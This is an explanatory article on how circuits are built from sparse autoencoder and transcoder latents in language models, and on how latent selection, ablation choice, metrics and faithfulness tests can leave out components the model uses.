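# Sparse autoencoder circuits: how selecting latents can leave out parts of a model that matter

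## Background: latents, ablations and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal activity to work out how the network computes its outputs. They often identify a circuit, which is a small part of a language model that accounts for one behaviour, such as preferring "is" to "are" after a singular subject. In a sparse autoencoder circuit, the parts are *latents*, units that a second, separately trained network (the sparse autoencoder, or SAE) extracts from the language model's activity. A scoring rule selects the latents and may keep fewer than a hundred out of many thousands. For any such circuit, it is an open question whether the rule discarded something that the model uses.

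### The residual stream and its neurons

A language model of the transformer type splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small conventional neural network) works on one position at a time. Both parts take the current vector as input and add their output to it instead of replacing it. If $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer $i$, then

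$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}.$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a unit in layer 2 can affect layer 20 directly as well as through the layers in between. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one raw score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A fixed function, the softmax, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

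Many neurons, the individual hidden units of the MLP parts, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This is a problem for building circuits from neurons, which are otherwise the obvious units to use. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* as a network representing more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more properties than that, some of their directions must overlap. A readout along one of these directions then also picks up part of the properties whose directions overlap with it.

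Networks can tolerate this when each property is rare. In the extreme case, two properties share one number, with one stored as positive values and the other as negative. If they seldom occur together, the positive part recovers the first property and the negative part the second. Shi and colleagues report that a nonlinear rule recovers both almost perfectly as the properties become rarer, while any linear rule leaves at least half of each property's variance unexplained. They also point out that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, since perfectly separate directions also produce them if the directions don't line up with the neurons.

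### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model as a sum of a few learned directions. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*,

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Here $v_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, a fixed unit vector, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation, which is zero for most latents on any given token. The term $b$ is a constant bias vector, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the SAE error, the part that the sum does not reconstruct.

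A toy case with three dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let $v_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $b = (0.1, 0, 0.2)$, and suppose the model produces $x = (2.8, 0.8, 0.1)$. If the SAE sets $f_1 = 2$ and $f_2 = 1$, with every other latent at zero, the reconstruction is

$$2\,(1, 0, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0.1, 0, 0.2) = (2.7, 0.8, 0.2),$$

and the error is $(0.1, 0, -0.1)$. If the first latent were active on plural nouns and the second on words for people, this might be the activation on the word "teachers". Those labels are not part of the decomposition, though. Researchers supply them by looking at the texts on which a latent is most active, and they can get them wrong.

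The two directions in this example overlap, which is why the SAE can't find $f_1$ by simply projecting onto $v_1$. Projecting $x - b$ that way gives 2.7 instead of 2, because the projection also takes in 0.6 from the second latent and 0.1 from the error. SAEs therefore have a separate encoder, with its own learned weights:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

The quantity inside the brackets is the pre-activation, and $\sigma$ is a rule that decides which latents stay on.

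Two numbers describe the size of an SAE. Its width is the total number of latents, which is far larger than the dimension of $x$: Marks and colleagues used 64 latents per dimension for the small model Pythia-70M, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The other number, usually written $L_0$, is how many latents are active on a typical token. In one of their comparisons Gao and colleagues held it at 128. Fewer active latents are easier to read but reconstruct the activation less well, and most training schemes weigh one against the other in a single loss:

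$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error (with $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction), $S$ penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them.

SAEs commonly use one of three activation rules. ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation. JumpReLU keeps those above a threshold $\theta$ that the SAE learns separately for each latent, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest. The table shows what each rule keeps from two invented sets of four pre-activations.

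| Rule | On (2.0, 1.0, 0.3, −0.4) | On (2.0, 1.0, 0.9, −0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 1.0, 0.3, 0 | 2.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 2.0, 1.0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 1.0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 1.0, 0, 0 |

ReLU keeps small stray values, such as the 0.3 in the first column. A pre-activation is often slightly positive even when what the latent represents is absent. Lowering the encoder's bias by 0.3 would remove the stray value, but it would also reduce the genuine 2.0 to 1.7. To avoid this trade-off, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which use a threshold that sets small values to zero and leaves large ones unchanged. The older penalty on the sum of activations (the L1 norm) has a similar side effect, because it pushes all activations toward zero. JumpReLU SAEs replace it with a penalty on the number of active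 latents, and TopK SAEs need no penalty because they fix that number.

With TopK, whether a latent is on depends on the values of the other latents. The 0.9 in the second column would have passed the threshold of 0.5, but TopK turns it off because two other values are larger.

A transcoder is closely related to an SAE. An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder receives an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, also as a sparse sum of directions. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) wanted a replacement for the MLP computation that would let them split the direct link between an earlier and a later latent at the same token into two factors: the earlier latent's activation on the current input, and a dot product of learned weights that is the same for every input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026)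 explains that a cross-layer transcoder predicts contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs.

### Measuring what a latent does

A latent may be active, and easy to label, without affecting the behaviour under study. To find out whether it has an effect, researchers intervene on it and watch a number. That number, the metric, has to track the behaviour. For subject-verb agreement Marks and colleagues use

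$$m(x) = \log P(\text{are} \mid x) - \log P(\text{is} \mid x),$$

which is the same as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", because the softmax's normalising term cancels. The metric is negative when the model favours "is".

The intervention needs a pair of prompts that differ in one respect, here "The teacher" (the clean prompt) and "The teachers" (the patch prompt). One runs the model on each and stores the activations. Then one runs the clean prompt again, but with the activation $a$ of a single unit set to the value it had on the patch prompt, and lets all later layers respond. The resulting change in the metric is the unit's indirect effect:

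$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

The "do" marks a value the experimenter sets. The effect is called "indirect", a term from the statistics of causal mediation, because the unit is a mediator between the input and the output.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after "The teacher" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.40 and "are" 0.05. The metric is $\log(0.05/0.40) = -2.08$. A latent that is active on plural subjects is 0 on this prompt and 3 on "The teachers". Setting it to 3 on "The teacher" changes the probabilities to 0.20 for "is" and 0.10 for "are", so the metric rises to $-0.69$ and the indirect effect is $+1.39$. If the metric on "The teachers" is $+2.08$, changing this one latent covers a third of the difference in the metric between the two prompts. Three such latents would not necessarily cover all of it, because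 later layers respond to combinations of latents and the effects may not add up.

This calculation is exact, but it takes a separate run of the model for every unit, and an SAE has thousands of units at every token position. Researchers therefore mostly use attribution scores, which estimate all the indirect effects at once from gradients.

### Three kinds of ablation

Replacing a unit's activation with a stand-in is called ablation, and the stand-in need not come from a paired prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over the task data. Inserting the value from another input, as above, goes by several names, among them activation patching and resample ablation. The choice sounds like a technicality, but it isn't. Take three hypothetical latents on the clean prompt "The teacher", with the mean computed over just the two prompts:

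| Latent is active on | "The teacher" | "The teachers" | Zero | Mean | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural subjects | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| singular subjects | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| any noun | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Zero ablation shows no effect for the plural latent because its value is already 0, whereas patching gave an effect of $+1.39$. Agreement may well depend on the noun latent too, but that latent has the same value on both prompts, so patching and mean ablation leave it unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a realistic example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" locates components that handle the particular politician, but misses any component that registers only that the answer is a country.

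None of the three methods is correct in every case. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for neurons and attention heads, and using it can push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes an exception for SAE latents because their default value is zero. Averages can be unnatural too (the plural latent above doesn't take the value 1.5 on either prompt). Patching always inserts a value that the model does produce, which is the main reason *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it probably the most principled option. However, it requires a suitable second prompt. Where Marks and colleagues had only single prompts, they used zero instead.

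### Circuits as selections

A model's computation forms a graph whose nodes are the model's units. An edge runs from one node to another when the first node's output to the residual stream is part of the second node's input. A circuit is a subgraph, containing some of the nodes and usually some of the edges, that is used to explain one behaviour. Early work used whole attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes. In an SAE circuit the nodes are latents and SAE errors, and the same latent at two token positions counts as two nodes.

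Latents can legitimately be treated as parts of the model, even though they come from a different network, because the right-hand side of the decomposition above equals $x$ exactly when the error term is included. The full graph of latents and errors therefore computes the same thing as the original model.

It is less clear than it was that latents are the best nodes. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues recovered most of the model's performance with fewer than 100 nodes, counting both latents and errors, but needed around 1,500 neurons to recover half of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reran the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B and attributed much of the gap to where neurons are measured. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, after its last matrix has mixed the hidden units. Using the hidden units instead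 made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and with a better attribution method, about 200 neurons gave nearly the full performance. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many late-layer transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons. They also found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as interpretable as a latent's, but that the neuron is less interpretable across its whole range of activations. Polysemanticity is real, but it seems to have been overstated for strong activations. Circuits built from neurons also include only a selection of them.

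A selection can lose most of a model's performance on a task. Marks and colleagues found a circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with a noun several words back. They set a high threshold to keep the circuit small enough to label by hand, and got 86 nodes. With every other node held at its average, those 86 retained about a fifth of the model's performance. The rest depended on nodes in the graph that fell below the threshold.

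A circuit that retains nearly all of a model's performance can still leave out parts that matter. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically test whether a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour and don't claim to have found the smallest one. A sufficient circuit also may not be the only one. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and found that circuits with different edges performed the same task about equally well. An edge missing from one circuit could therefore matter in another. Similarly, a latent may be missing from an SAE circuit because the model doesn't use it, or because the chosen prompts, ablation and score give it a value below the threshold even though the model uses it on every prompt.

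## How latents are assembled into a circuit

Marks and colleagues built a procedure for Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and later methods are mostly variations on it. The procedure estimates the indirect effect of every latent and every SAE error, discards the nodes with small estimates, and then does the same for the connections between the remaining nodes. Several of its settings determine which latents can enter the circuit, regardless of how accurate the estimates are.

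### Putting the autoencoders inside the model

Marks and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each layer. At each of these places they replace the activation $x$, during a run of the model, with its decomposition into latents and SAE error. The model's output stays the same, but the latent activations $f_i$ and the error $\epsilon$ are now steps in the computation, and ordinary differentiation software can return a gradient for each of them. The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes as one nudges that unit. For a latent, it is the gradient at $x$ projected onto the latent's decoder direction:

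$$\nabla_{f_i} m = \nabla_x m \cdot v_i.$$

If the gradient at $x$ is $(0.2, -0.1, 0.3)$ and the decoder direction is $(1, 0, 0)$, the latent's gradient is 0.2.

The software computes the error term as $x$ minus the reconstruction, so raising $f_i$ changes the reconstruction and the error by equal and opposite amounts. Their sum stays the same, and every latent would get a gradient of zero. To prevent this, Marks and colleagues treat the error as a constant when differentiating with respect to the latents. This alone would make the gradients for earlier layers wrong, so they also copy the gradient at $x$ straight back past the SAE.

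### Scoring one latent

The simplest score, attribution patching, needs two forward runs (one on the clean prompt and one on the patch prompt) and one backward pass to collect the gradients. It multiplies the gradient by the change in activation:

$$\hat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

This is a first-order approximation that extends the slope at the clean activation in a straight line to the patch activation. Those three passes give scores for all nodes at once.

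Marks and colleagues mostly use a more expensive score, integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between the two activations:

$$\hat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\right)(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

They use $N = 10$ points, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 0.9. (Their paper prints the sum without the factor $1/N$, which an average requires.)

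The invented latent for plural subjects has an activation of 0 on "The teacher" and 3 on "The teachers", and its exact indirect effect was $+1.39$. Suppose the gradient rises steadily from 0.2 at activation 0 to 0.725 at activation 3, because later layers respond more strongly as the plural signal gets clearer. Attribution patching uses only the gradient at 0 and gives $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at ten activations, from 3.0 down to 0.3 in steps of 0.3. The average is 0.489, so the score is $0.489 \times 3 = 1.47$. This is slightly above the exact value because the ten points include the patch end of the range, where the gradient is highest, but not the clean end, where it is lowest.

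The extra accuracy requires more than ten times as many backward passes. Nodes that don't depend on each other can share a pass, but a node can't share one with a node downstream of it, so the number of passes grows with the depth of the model as well as with $N$. Marks and colleagues say this was manageable because their models were small.

For single prompts, where the stand-in is zero, the first-order score becomes $-a\,\nabla_a m$, the estimated effect of switching the latent off.

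### From scores to a graph

A node enters the circuit if the absolute value of its score exceeds a node threshold $T_N$. Because the rule ignores the sign, the circuit can also include latents that push the model toward the wrong verb.

Edges get a similar score. For an upstream node $u$ and a downstream node $d$ in adjacent parts of the model,

$$\hat{\text{IE}}_{u \to d} = \nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

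If $u$ changes by 3, each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 0.3 to the metric, then the edge from $u$ to $d$ scores $3 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.45$. When an edge connects one layer's residual stream to the next, part of the influence travels through the attention and MLP nodes in between. Those nodes have their own edges, so Marks and colleagues subtract that part. If 0.2 of the 0.5 went through an MLP latent, the residual edge would score $3 \times (0.5 - 0.2) \times 0.3 = 0.27$. They then discard every edge that scores below a threshold $T_E$.

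These scores are for one pair of prompts, but a circuit has to cover a whole dataset. The agreement prompts follow templates that always put the subject at the same position, so Marks and colleagues average each node's score over the prompts separately for each position. In free text, positions don't correspond across prompts, so they first add up a latent's scores over all positions in a prompt and then average over prompts. Each latent then appears in the circuit once. Either average can be small for a latent that has a large effect on only a few prompts.

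### The agreement circuit

The 86-node circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" came from thresholds of 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges. Marks and colleagues labelled its latents by hand and described two pathways from the subject to the verb.

One pathway starts from latents at the embedding and in the MLPs that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. These latents then promote matching verb forms regardless of sentence structure. The other pathway starts from the same latents but goes through the relative clause. At the token after the subject, latents detect a word such as "that", which opens the clause. Attention moves the subject's number to the clause's last token, where later latents promote a singular or plural verb.

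The circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars") shares over 85 percent of its latents with the relative-clause circuit, and many of the same latents detect both kinds of phrase. Marks and colleagues infer that Pythia-70M processes the two structures in mostly the same way, although a grammarian would distinguish them. They found less overlap with the circuits for simple sentences, for which they used thresholds twice as high. They set the node threshold at 0.25 for predicting "to" after certain verbs and at 0.4 for continuing number sequences. A latent with a score of 0.15 would therefore be included in the relative-clause circuit but left out of the other three kinds, so its absence from one of those is by itself only weak evidence that it doesn't matter there.

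### Keeping a fixed number

Top-K selection instead fixes the number of latents and lets the cut-off vary. Suppose four latents score 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05 on one prompt, and 0.2, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03 on another. A threshold of 0.1 keeps three latents on the first prompt and one on the second. Top-2 keeps two on each, so it drops a latent that scores 0.3 on the first prompt and keeps one that scores 0.05 on the second. Top-K makes circuits easier to compare and plan for, but it can leave out more on prompts where the model's computation is spread over many latents.

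Dunefsky and colleagues apply the rule step by step to transcoder latents. They start from one late latent and keep only the $k$ earlier latents that contribute most to its activation. They then find the top contributors to each of those, keep the $k$ strongest paths, and repeat until the paths reach a chosen length. Finally, they merge the paths into one circuit. Because they rank paths individually, the circuit can leave out an early latent that contributes a little through each of twenty paths, even if its total contribution is the largest.

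*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* combines top-K selection with a vote. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the study keeps the highest-scoring few percent of nodes, then retains those that appear in at least a set share of the prompts, usually half. It computes the scores in two ways, with integrated gradients and with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. With the top 10 percent of nodes and a half-of-prompts vote, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23 percent of their combined nodes when the nodes were attention heads and MLP blocks, and 16 percent when they were neurons. Under integrated gradients, the circuits of two different tasks shared 56 percent. The nodes in the main experiments were not latents, but the selection procedure is the same, and the result suggests that the choice of score can affect which nodes end up in a circuit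 more than the choice of task does.

### Attribution graphs

Transcoders allow a different way of computing the connections. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace all of a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and draw a graph for one prompt at a time. The replacement alone is a rough copy of the model. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. They therefore add back the difference between the true and predicted MLP outputs, as error nodes, for the prompt under study. They also hold the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation layers' scaling factors at their values for that prompt. The copy's output then matches the original's exactly.

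The only nonlinear step left is each latent's own activation function. A latent's pre-activation is therefore a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is an edge:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source latent and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all linear routes from its decoder directions to the target's encoder direction. These edges are exact for the copy, whereas the edges of an SAE circuit use slopes to approximate effects across an MLP. The copy's mechanisms may still differ from the original model's. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated upstream latents in the original model, the size of the effect on downstream latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph predicted. This is good support for using the graphs to form hypotheses, but individual connections may still be wrong.

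A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs heavy pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the inputs to every node so that they sum to 1. With $A$ now standing for the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of one node on another is the total over all paths of any length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

For example, suppose an output logit gets 0.5 of its input from latent P, 0.3 from latent Q and 0.2 from an error node. P gets 0.6 of its input from an earlier latent R, and Q gets 0.7 of its input from R. R has no direct edge to the logit, but its influence summed over both paths is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.51$, slightly more than P's 0.5. Summing over paths can therefore keep an early latent that acts through many weak paths, which ranking each path separately could drop.

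By default, the pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output logits, and then the edges responsible for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they picked them by hand to balance keeping important paths against keeping the graph readable. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, they report how the result depends on the node threshold. The last column measures how much of the input to influential nodes comes from latents still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes.

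| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Input accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The 181 nodes that separate the first row from the default together account for 0.17 of the score, an average of about 0.001 each. Most may be dispensable individually, but a reader of the 55-node graph can't tell which.

One such graph explains how the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". It has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through latents that promote the word's first letter in its correct position in the acronym, and all three lead to latents that promote "DAG".

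### Pruning before interpreting

Labelling a latent takes human or machine effort, and a cross-layer transcoder may have millions of them. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, therefore select first and label only what survives. Their score is again a change in activation times a gradient. A cross-layer latent writes to several layers, so they sum over the places $s$ that it writes to:

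$$S(f, t) = \sum_s \big(\Delta a_f(t)\,W_f^{(s)}\big) \cdot \nabla_{h_s(t)} m.$$

Here $\Delta a_f(t)$ is the latent's activation at token $t$ on the clean prompt minus its activation on a corrupted one, $W_f^{(s)}$ is the vector it writes to place $s$, and $h_s(t)$ is the model's activation there. On each prompt, Chen and colleagues keep the $K$ highest-scoring occurrences (one latent at one token), with $K$ between 50 and 800. The list of latents to label includes every latent kept on at least one prompt, so it can include a latent that matters on only one prompt, which the half-of-prompts vote would exclude.

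They also try to correct the ranking near the cut-off, because a latent with a low score of its own may matter in combination with others. For a latent $b$ near the cut-off and a latent $c$ safely above it, they measure how much of the metric the pair restores beyond what the two restore separately:

$$\text{Syn}(b, c) = M(\{b, c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\}).$$

They do this with eight sampled partners and raise $b$'s rank if the median is positive. In Llama-3.2-1B, this brought in a first-layer latent that had fallen just below the cut-off. The latent is active on tokens beginning with J, such as "Jacob", and it strengthened the effect of a later latent for given names.

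The re-ranking helped only with very small circuits. One of the tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the name that occurs only once. Chen and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how far the pruned model's predictions were from the original model's. For this task on Llama, the re-ranking lowered the divergence from 1.33 to 1.22 at $K = 50$ but made no difference at $K = 200$.

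Selecting latents by score works much better than selecting them at random. It took about 4,000 randomly chosen active latents to match the KL divergence of the 100 highest-scoring ones. But Chen and colleagues go further than their results allow when they conclude that the vast majority of active latents are causally irrelevant. With $K = 100$, the Llama circuit retained only about a third of the full model's preference for the right name, and doubling $K$ raised this to 43 percent. The rest of the preference must come from latent occurrences below the cut-off, or from activity that the transcoder doesn't reconstruct.

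### What the comparison input leaves out

Both attribution formulas contain the factor $(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$. If a latent has the same activation on both prompts, this factor is zero, so the score is zero whatever the gradient. Computing the indirect effect exactly would also give zero.

The table shows how the choice of stand-in affects selection, using first-order scores for two of the hypothetical latents on "The teacher". The gradients are invented. The noun latent's gradient is negative because more activity in that latent makes "is" more likely relative to "are".

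| Latent is active on | Gradient | Activation on "The teacher" | Score against "The teachers" | Score against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural subjects | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 × (3 − 0) = 0.6 | 0.2 × (0 − 0) = 0 |
| any noun | −0.3 | 4 | −0.3 × (4 − 4) = 0 | −0.3 × (0 − 4) = 1.2 |

With a node threshold of 0.1, each comparison selects one of the two latents and discards the other. Switching off the noun latent would change the metric by an estimated 1.2, twice the effect of the plural latent, but a circuit built from singular-plural pairs will never include it.

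One can defend leaving out the latents that both prompts share, because the pair is meant to isolate how the model handles grammatical number from everything else a sentence requires. A circuit that included every latent needed to recognise nouns, or English, would be too large to read. This defence justifies describing the circuit as the part of the model that distinguishes the two prompts, but not as the part that does the task.

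Attribution graphs have the opposite problem, because they can leave out latents that matter by being inactive. Each graph covers one prompt, with no comparison prompt, and an edge is the source latent's activation times a weight, so a latent with zero activation has no outgoing edges. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has latents that promote declining to answer, and latents for familiar people and things suppress them. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" latents are inactive, which is part of the reason the model answers. The graph doesn't show these latents by default. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, and considering every latent active on at least one prompt of a pair. They expect such pairs to be important in future work, though pairs bring back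 the problem of the noun latent.

### What the metric leaves out

A metric that subtracts one answer's log probability from another's cancels any effect a latent has equally on both. Suppose that after "The teacher" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.40, "are" 0.05 and all other tokens a combined 0.55. A latent that is active wherever a verb is due adds 2 to the logits of both "is" and "are" and nothing to the others. Setting it to zero lowers the two probabilities to about 0.089 and 0.011. Both verbs are now unlikely, but their ratio is still 8 to 1 and the metric is still $-2.08$, so the latent's indirect effect is zero. If the metric had been the log probability of "is" alone, the effect would have been $-1.51$, larger in size than that of the plural latent.

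With more than two candidate answers, a latent that raises the logits of all of them may lose most of its score rather than all of it. Suppose the metric is the logit of the right answer minus the average logit of the wrong ones, and the prompt is "The capital of France is". A latent for capital cities adds 2.0 to the logit of "Paris" and 1.8 to each of "Rome", "Madrid" and "Berlin", so it contributes 0.2 to the metric. A latent for French things that adds 1.0 to "Paris" alone contributes 1.0, so it ranks higher even though it raises the logit of "Paris" by half as much.

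Some tools leave this choice to the user. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025), an open-source implementation of attribution graphs, needs only a prompt. By default it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95 percent of the probability. Each token has its own node, so the latent for an upcoming verb would keep its edges to both "is" and "are". Users can also trace back from the difference between two logits, which makes the latent's contributions to "is" and "are" cancel again.

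## How a circuit is tested for missing parts

Researchers check whether the selection left out something the model needs by ablating part of the graph, running the model again and measuring how much of the metric remains. They can ablate everything outside the circuit to test whether the circuit is enough for the task, or ablate the circuit to test whether the rest of the model can do the task without it. A circuit can do well on either test and still lack latents that matter.

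### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when only the circuit is working:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's average metric over a set of prompts, $m(C)$ is the average with every node outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average with every node ablated (the empty circuit). A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit.

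Suppose the metric is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one, and it averages 4.0 for the full model, 3.1 for the circuit and 1.0 for the empty circuit. Faithfulness is then $(3.1 - 1.0)/(4.0 - 1.0) = 0.7$. The plain ratio $3.1/4.0$ is about 0.78, but it counts the 1.0 that remains without any circuit as part of the circuit's contribution.

Marks and colleagues use mean ablation, with a separate average for each token position. The empty circuit therefore keeps whatever the prompts have in common, such as that a verb is due, and loses only what differs between them. They measure the score on sentences that they didn't use to find the circuit. Nodes in the early layers mostly respond to particular words, so a circuit's early nodes may be of no use on new sentences with different words. They therefore start the test at layer 2 and leave the earlier layers intact, so omitting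 a latent from those layers doesn't lower the circuit's score.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, left much more of the model intact. They explained how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit consists of 26 attention heads, and they never ablated the MLPs when testing it. Separately, they found that removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later MLPs together left the model unable to do the task. The faithfulness score of the 26 heads was therefore measured with every MLP intact.

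### Completeness

A faithful circuit may be only one of several ways the model can do the task. The simplest test is to ablate the circuit and compute the same score for the rest of the model, $F(M \setminus C)$. The ideal result is 0. If ablating the circuit lowered the metric in the example above from 4.0 to 1.6, the rest of the model would score $(1.6 - 1.0)/3.0 = 0.2$. Arora and colleagues call this score "completeness", but a lower value is better, so "complement score" is a clearer name.

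Wang and colleagues use a more demanding test. One picks some nodes $K$ from the circuit, ablates them in both the circuit and the full model, and compares the results:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

If the circuit contains everything that matters, damaging it should have the same effect as damaging the model in the same place, so the difference should be small for every choice of $K$. (Wang and colleagues compare the average metrics directly. Using $F$ only changes the scale.) When $K$ is empty, the comparison tests faithfulness, and when $K$ is the whole circuit, it gives the complement score. Choosing only part of the circuit as $K$ can reveal omissions that both of these tests miss.

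Four invented models show how the tests can give conflicting results. Each latent has the value 1 when it is working and 0 when ablated, and the metric is 4 for each full model.

| Model | Metric | Circuit | Faithfulness | Complement score | Score after ablating A: circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | 4·max(A, B) | A | 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Both needed | 4·A·B | A | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
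| Gate | 4·G·max(A, B) | G, A | 1 | 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Cancelling | 4·A + 2·D − 2·E | A | 1 | 0 | 0 / 0 |

In the stand-in model, a circuit containing only A is faithful, but B can do the same job, so the complement score reveals that B was left out. In the model that needs both latents, the same circuit passes the complement test even though it lacks half of the mechanism, because ablating A stops the whole computation. A complement score of 0 therefore shows that the circuit contains something necessary, which may be a single latent.

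The gate model is more troublesome because its circuit passes both of the usual tests. B can replace A only while G is working, and the complement test ablates G together with A. Only ablating A by itself shows that the model still works without A and the circuit doesn't. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that behave somewhat like B. These "backup name mover heads" copy the right name to the output only after researchers ablate the heads that normally do it.

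The cancelling model passes even the subset test, for every choice of $K$. D and E both affect the metric, but their effects add up to zero, and the test always ablates or keeps them together. Finding them requires ablating some of the nodes outside the circuit while keeping others.

Testing every subset is feasible only for the smallest circuits. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and an 86-node circuit has about $8 \times 10^{25}$, so researchers can only sample subsets or search for bad ones. Wang et al. report that their circuit did much better than a simpler one that was also faithful, but failed the hardest tests. Faithfulness alone would have given no reason to look for the heads the simpler circuit lacked. Marks et al. and Arora et al. report faithfulness and the complement score for their circuits, so they don't test for the kind of omission in the gate model.

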